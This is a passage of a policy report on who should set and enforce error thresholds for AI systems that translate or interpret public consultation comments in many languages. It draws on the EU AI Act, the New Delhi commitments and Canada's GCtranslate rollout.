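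Translators' knowledge is most useful for deciding what counts as an error and how serious it is. *Participatory research with professional translators* (2026) describes a project in which translators both help design the criteria for judging machine translations and apply them. They negotiate with researchers where technical scores conflict with professional standards. The project also deals openly with the higher prestige of some regional varieties, a problem translators can worsen if they were all trained in the standard language.

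Speakers of the affected languages bear most of the harm from misreadings, so they have the best claim to help set the threshold. They can also judge whether a particular mistake is minor or insulting. Most of them, like most officials, will need help interpreting confidence intervals.

But their interests differ. A Swahili speaker who opposes the dam has a reason to tolerate a system that turns support into opposition. The organisers should therefore include people from both sides on the panel, and the panel should set its limit before anyone knows which side the tested system's errors favour.

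Independent auditors have the statistical skill and usually no stake in the dam. But if the organisation hires and pays them, they have a reason to please it. They also have no special knowledge of how much a misread objection matters, and nobody elected them to decide. Their authority is therefore limited to measuring fidelity and reporting how uncertain the measurement is.

Regulators and standards bodies have a mandate to set rules, and they can bind organisations that would never convene a panel. But they write rules for thousands of cases at once, so they cannot know in advance that the comments supporting a particular dam will exceed half the total by 100. Standards for human translation avoid this problem by regulating the process. ISO 17100, the international standard for translation services, requires qualified translators and a check by a second person, but sets no maximum error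 rate.

### The New Delhi commitments and the EU AI Act

At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, organisers launched voluntary commitments for companies that develop the most advanced models. According to Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, these include a clear but nonbinding requirement to evaluate models in multiple languages. They consider it a major step because it recognises that current tests miss much of how people use languages around the world, but they warn that companies could treat it as a box-checking exercise.

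The commitment, as they describe it, is to run tests, so a company can fulfil it regardless of the results. They mention no minimum score for any language. They also report that many languages with millions of speakers appear in only one evaluation benchmark, so a company could keep its promise with a test that has little to do with reading opinions.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is binding, and its rules for "high-risk" systems address thresholds more directly. Article 15 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy", which the provider must declare in the instructions for use. Article 9 requires the provider to reduce risks until it judges the remaining risk acceptable, and to test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it has defined beforehand. Article 13 requires the instructions to describe, where appropriate, how the system performs for the groups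 of people it is meant for.

An honest provider could use these articles to set and publish a limit for every language. But the Act does not give a number, and for most high-risk systems the provider checks its own compliance, so the company that benefits from a pass also decides what is appropriate. Speakers of a language could count as a group under Article 13, though it doesn't mention languages. Olofsson (2026) criticises the Act in *The Multilingual AI Gap Is Not Closing. It Is Being Rebranded* for not requiring a system to perform equally well in the languages of the people it serves, and finds the same omission in South Korea's AI law and the Council of Europe's AI treaty.

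Most systems that process people's values probably fall outside the EU AI Act's high-risk rules. The Act lists hiring, marking exams and deciding who gets public benefits as high-risk uses, but not sorting comments in a consultation. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them.

The Act's requirement to define thresholds before testing is still worth copying. A public body could include this requirement in its contract with a developer, and add that the developer must report results by language and must not choose the thresholds.

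### How Canada judged GCtranslate

Canada's federal employees use an AI tool called GCtranslate to translate between English and French. It mostly handles officials' own texts rather than the public's opinions, but it shows how a government with strong language laws decides that a system is good enough.

The department that runs the federal Translation Bureau launched the tool for its own staff in June 2025. Zepporah Toh, an official who worked on the tool, recalls in the Canada School of Public Service's *The GCtranslate Prototype, by Public Services and Procurement Canada* (2026) that senior executives asked for the smallest version employees could use. The usual approvals would have taken two or three years, and the team "did not have the time to actually go through all of those processes". Delay was also risky because employees were already pasting government documents into free internet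 tools.

In October 2025, the minister responsible told a parliamentary committee that GCtranslate translated official documents faster, more securely and more cheaply (House of Commons, *Témoignages*, 2025). By June 2026, the government was extending the tool to the whole federal public service after a pilot in seven departments and agencies that it called successful (Government of Canada, *GCtranslate deployed government-wide to support official languages in the federal public service*, 2026). The government's announcement says that professional translators assess the quality of the results, but it doesn't state what quality they require.

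*Policy Implementation Notice for Departmental Adoption of GCtranslate*, from the Office of the Chief Information Officer of Canada, makes GCtranslate the default tool for routine internal translation. The notice bases this decision on a review of the tool's capabilities and its compliance with security and privacy standards, but gives no error rate. Departments have 90 days to confirm that they have adopted the tool, and the office will reassess the policy within two years.

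The only figure that resembles a test result is user satisfaction, which the Translation Bureau's presentation *GCtranslate* reports as above 90%. But the users are the employees who request translations, and the people who read the translations may judge them differently. About 70% of the tool's output is from English to French, according to the Translation Bureau's *Data and facts for fiscal year 2025–2026*. An employee who writes in English and needs a French version may be pleased with the speed but unable to spot the mistakes.

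The same page gives the tool's volume, about 380 million words by the end of June 2026, but not its accuracy. The bureau does publish exam results for human interpreters, although interpreting speech is a different job. Since October 2021, 44 of 332 attempts at its accreditation exam have succeeded, and all 21 candidates failed in November 2024.

In autumn 2026 the press reported numerous errors from the tool's first six months. According to 98.5 FM's *Quand la traduction automatique dérape*, the tool translated "Buy Canadian Policy" as an instruction to buy a Canadian policy, and "cum growth", short for cumulative growth, as a reference to semen. MobileSyrup's *The government's AI translation tool keeps making mistakes* (2026) reported the errors in early November.

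A few absurd mistakes among hundreds of millions of words don't show that the tool is bad, and later improvements may have fixed them. But because the government published no threshold, neither it nor its critics can show whether these errors exceed what it had decided to tolerate. The official languages commissioner, Kelly Burke, told The Canadian Press that translation must meet the "highest standards of quality" and that a qualified professional needs to be involved. She is asking for human review more than setting a threshold, since nobody can measure whether a tool has met the highest standards.

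Canada does have a sensible rule about the consequences of errors. In *Using artificial intelligence for translation purposes*, the Translation Bureau advises users to consider whether an error could endanger someone, lead to legal action or violate someone's language rights, and if so to involve a professional translator. The policy notice requires professional review of high-impact translations, such as those for the public or for ministers. Both apply Rudner's principle that the care required depends on the harm a mistake could do.

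The rule has a gap that matters for consultations. If an English-speaking analyst uses the tool to read French comments, the translation stays inside the department and could pass as routine internal use. But an error would change what the government believes a citizen said. A department that follows the rule literally might check the French version of its press release more carefully than its translations of the comments that informed the release.

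### Coverage, scores and community control

Some critics would not be satisfied even if Canada published error rates for every language. Olofsson argues that governments and companies treat linguistic inclusion as a matter of coverage, to be achieved with more data, more languages and higher scores, while speakers have little say in how others collect and label their language, what counts as "working", or who bears the consequences of failure. She wants communities to have decision-making power over data about their languages, and points to Masakhane, a network of more than 2,000 researchers on African languages, whose principles include community ownership of data.

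Shi and DiFranzo (2026) reach a similar conclusion in their research review, *Culturally-Grounded Governance for Multilingual Language Models*. They identify as one of the main problems that marginalised language communities lack ways to hold anyone to account, and they deliberately propose no new benchmark.

The criticism applies most clearly to scores from translated exam questions. It applies less to an error rate measured on real comments that Swahili speakers have labeled. But those speakers may have had no say in the categories, the error limit or the decision to use AI. A system could pass every test in this report and still process comments from people who would have refused its use.

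A community's right to reject a system is of little use unless the community knows how often the system misreads comments. Without that figure, it has to rely on the developer's word or on a few bad examples. Bhatia and Vashistha argue that independently created evaluations would help experts in a language reject systems when necessary.

Participation also takes people's time. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues cite research that found little trust between technology companies and civil society, because companies rarely consulted, communicated badly and failed to follow up. They recommend a framework from the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, which calls for a shared purpose, a process everyone has agreed to, and a report back on what the participants changed. For an audit, organisers could pay the panellists and tell them afterwards whether the government used their limit. They should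 also let the panel consider whether to use the system at all, because asking only about the percentage assumes that it should be used.

A right of refusal is only worth having if the organisation has promised in advance that people will read the comments instead. Otherwise the organisation could respond to a refusal by dropping the language.

### Who speaks for a language

Suppose the government agrees to let "the Swahili-speaking community" decide. Swahili speakers live in several countries, many of them grew up with another language, and no single body represents them all. A language academy is an authority on standard Swahili, but its members may care less whether the system understands the mixed speech of young people in Nairobi. An advocacy group may know the community well but may also have campaigned against the dam.

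Governments may offer to represent their people. Bhatia and Vashistha note that OpenAI builds models to specifications set in part by the government of the United Arab Emirates, and ask whether the government or the people get to say that a model works in a language. They worry about marginalised groups whose views differ from the government's. The danger is more direct in a consultation, because a government that wants to build a dam has an interest in how the system interprets objections to it.

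The problem is smaller if the organisers don't look for someone to represent a whole language. They can instead draw names by lot from the people who commented or might have, since these are the people with a claim to be involved. A lottery spares the organisers from judging which organisation is authentic, and it gives people outside any organisation a chance to serve. It works less well when only 60 people wrote in a language, because few may agree to serve and the other commenters may be able to identify those who do. Drawing lots within regions or age groups would help include speakers of less prestigious varieties.

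### When a consultation sets its own threshold

The government might instead use the consultation to ask all participants how much error they would accept. But if the system being tested also processes their answers, its errors can affect the threshold the auditor will apply to it.

Suppose the 1,000 Swahili speakers write about whether the limit should be 5% or 10%, and 550 of them want 5%. The system misreads 66 of those 550 as favouring 10%, and 9 of the other 450 as favouring 5%. It reports 493 people in favour of 5%, so the 10% limit wins. The system misread 7.5% of the speakers, so it would have failed the 5% limit that most of them wanted, but it passes the 10% limit that it reported they wanted.

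The organisers can easily avoid this circularity by using a tick-box question, which leaves nothing to interpret once speakers have checked the translation, or by having people read the answers.

Before a vote on the threshold, someone has to decide who may vote and what majority is required. Every democratic procedure has this circularity, and further consultation cannot remove it. The practical solution is for a body that people can challenge through elections or in court to set and publish the first rules. The commissioning government should therefore keep this role rather than hand it to a contractor.

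### Dividing the work

No single candidate has the knowledge, independence and mandate to do every task, so several must share them. The main options differ in who chooses the limit.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the limit | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The organisation does everything | The body that saves money from a pass | Quick, with one body clearly responsible | The people misread have no say |
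| Experts measure and decide | Auditors or researchers | Consistent across languages | Experts' values decide without a mandate |
| Experts measure and speakers can refuse | Speakers of each language | Those who bear the errors have control | Standards differ between languages |
| Experts measure and a mixed panel decides | Speakers, translators and officials | Costs and harms come up in one discussion | Slow, and officials may dominate |

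For a public consultation, the mixed panel seems best, as long as speakers of the affected languages hold most of the votes. Translators can explain which mistakes are hard to avoid, and officials can explain the costs. The auditor should run the test and answer questions about it, but not vote. It should report to the panel and the public as well as to the organisation that pays.

A panel that doesn't pay for human readers could demand near-perfection. The government can prevent this by giving the panel a fixed budget. At the earlier invented prices, $6,000 would pay for human reading of every Swahili comment. The same money could instead buy 1,200 readings of English comments, which would make the overall majority more certain. The panel exists to make choices like this, between treating Swahili speakers more fairly and protecting the result for everyone, and an auditor has no expertise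 that would settle them.

The government may have good reasons to depart from the panel's figure, such as a legal deadline. Unless it has to publish those reasons before the test, the panel's work could become what Olofsson calls the appearance of inclusion without any transfer of control.

Regulators could support the arrangement without setting the limit for every language themselves. They could require any public body that uses a value-processing system to publish, for each language, the system's error rate, the limit, who set the limit and when, and what happens to comments if the system exceeds it. They could also set a generous maximum that no panel's limit may exceed, which would protect speakers whose panel was badly chosen or under pressure.

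A town that receives 200 comments on a cycle path cannot convene a panel for each language, but it can usually have people read every comment instead. Public organisations that receive too many comments to read but cannot convene their own panels could share a standing panel for each common language and replace some of its members each year. They would still need to tell the panel what each consultation will decide, because a threshold that suits a cycle path may be far too loose for a dam.
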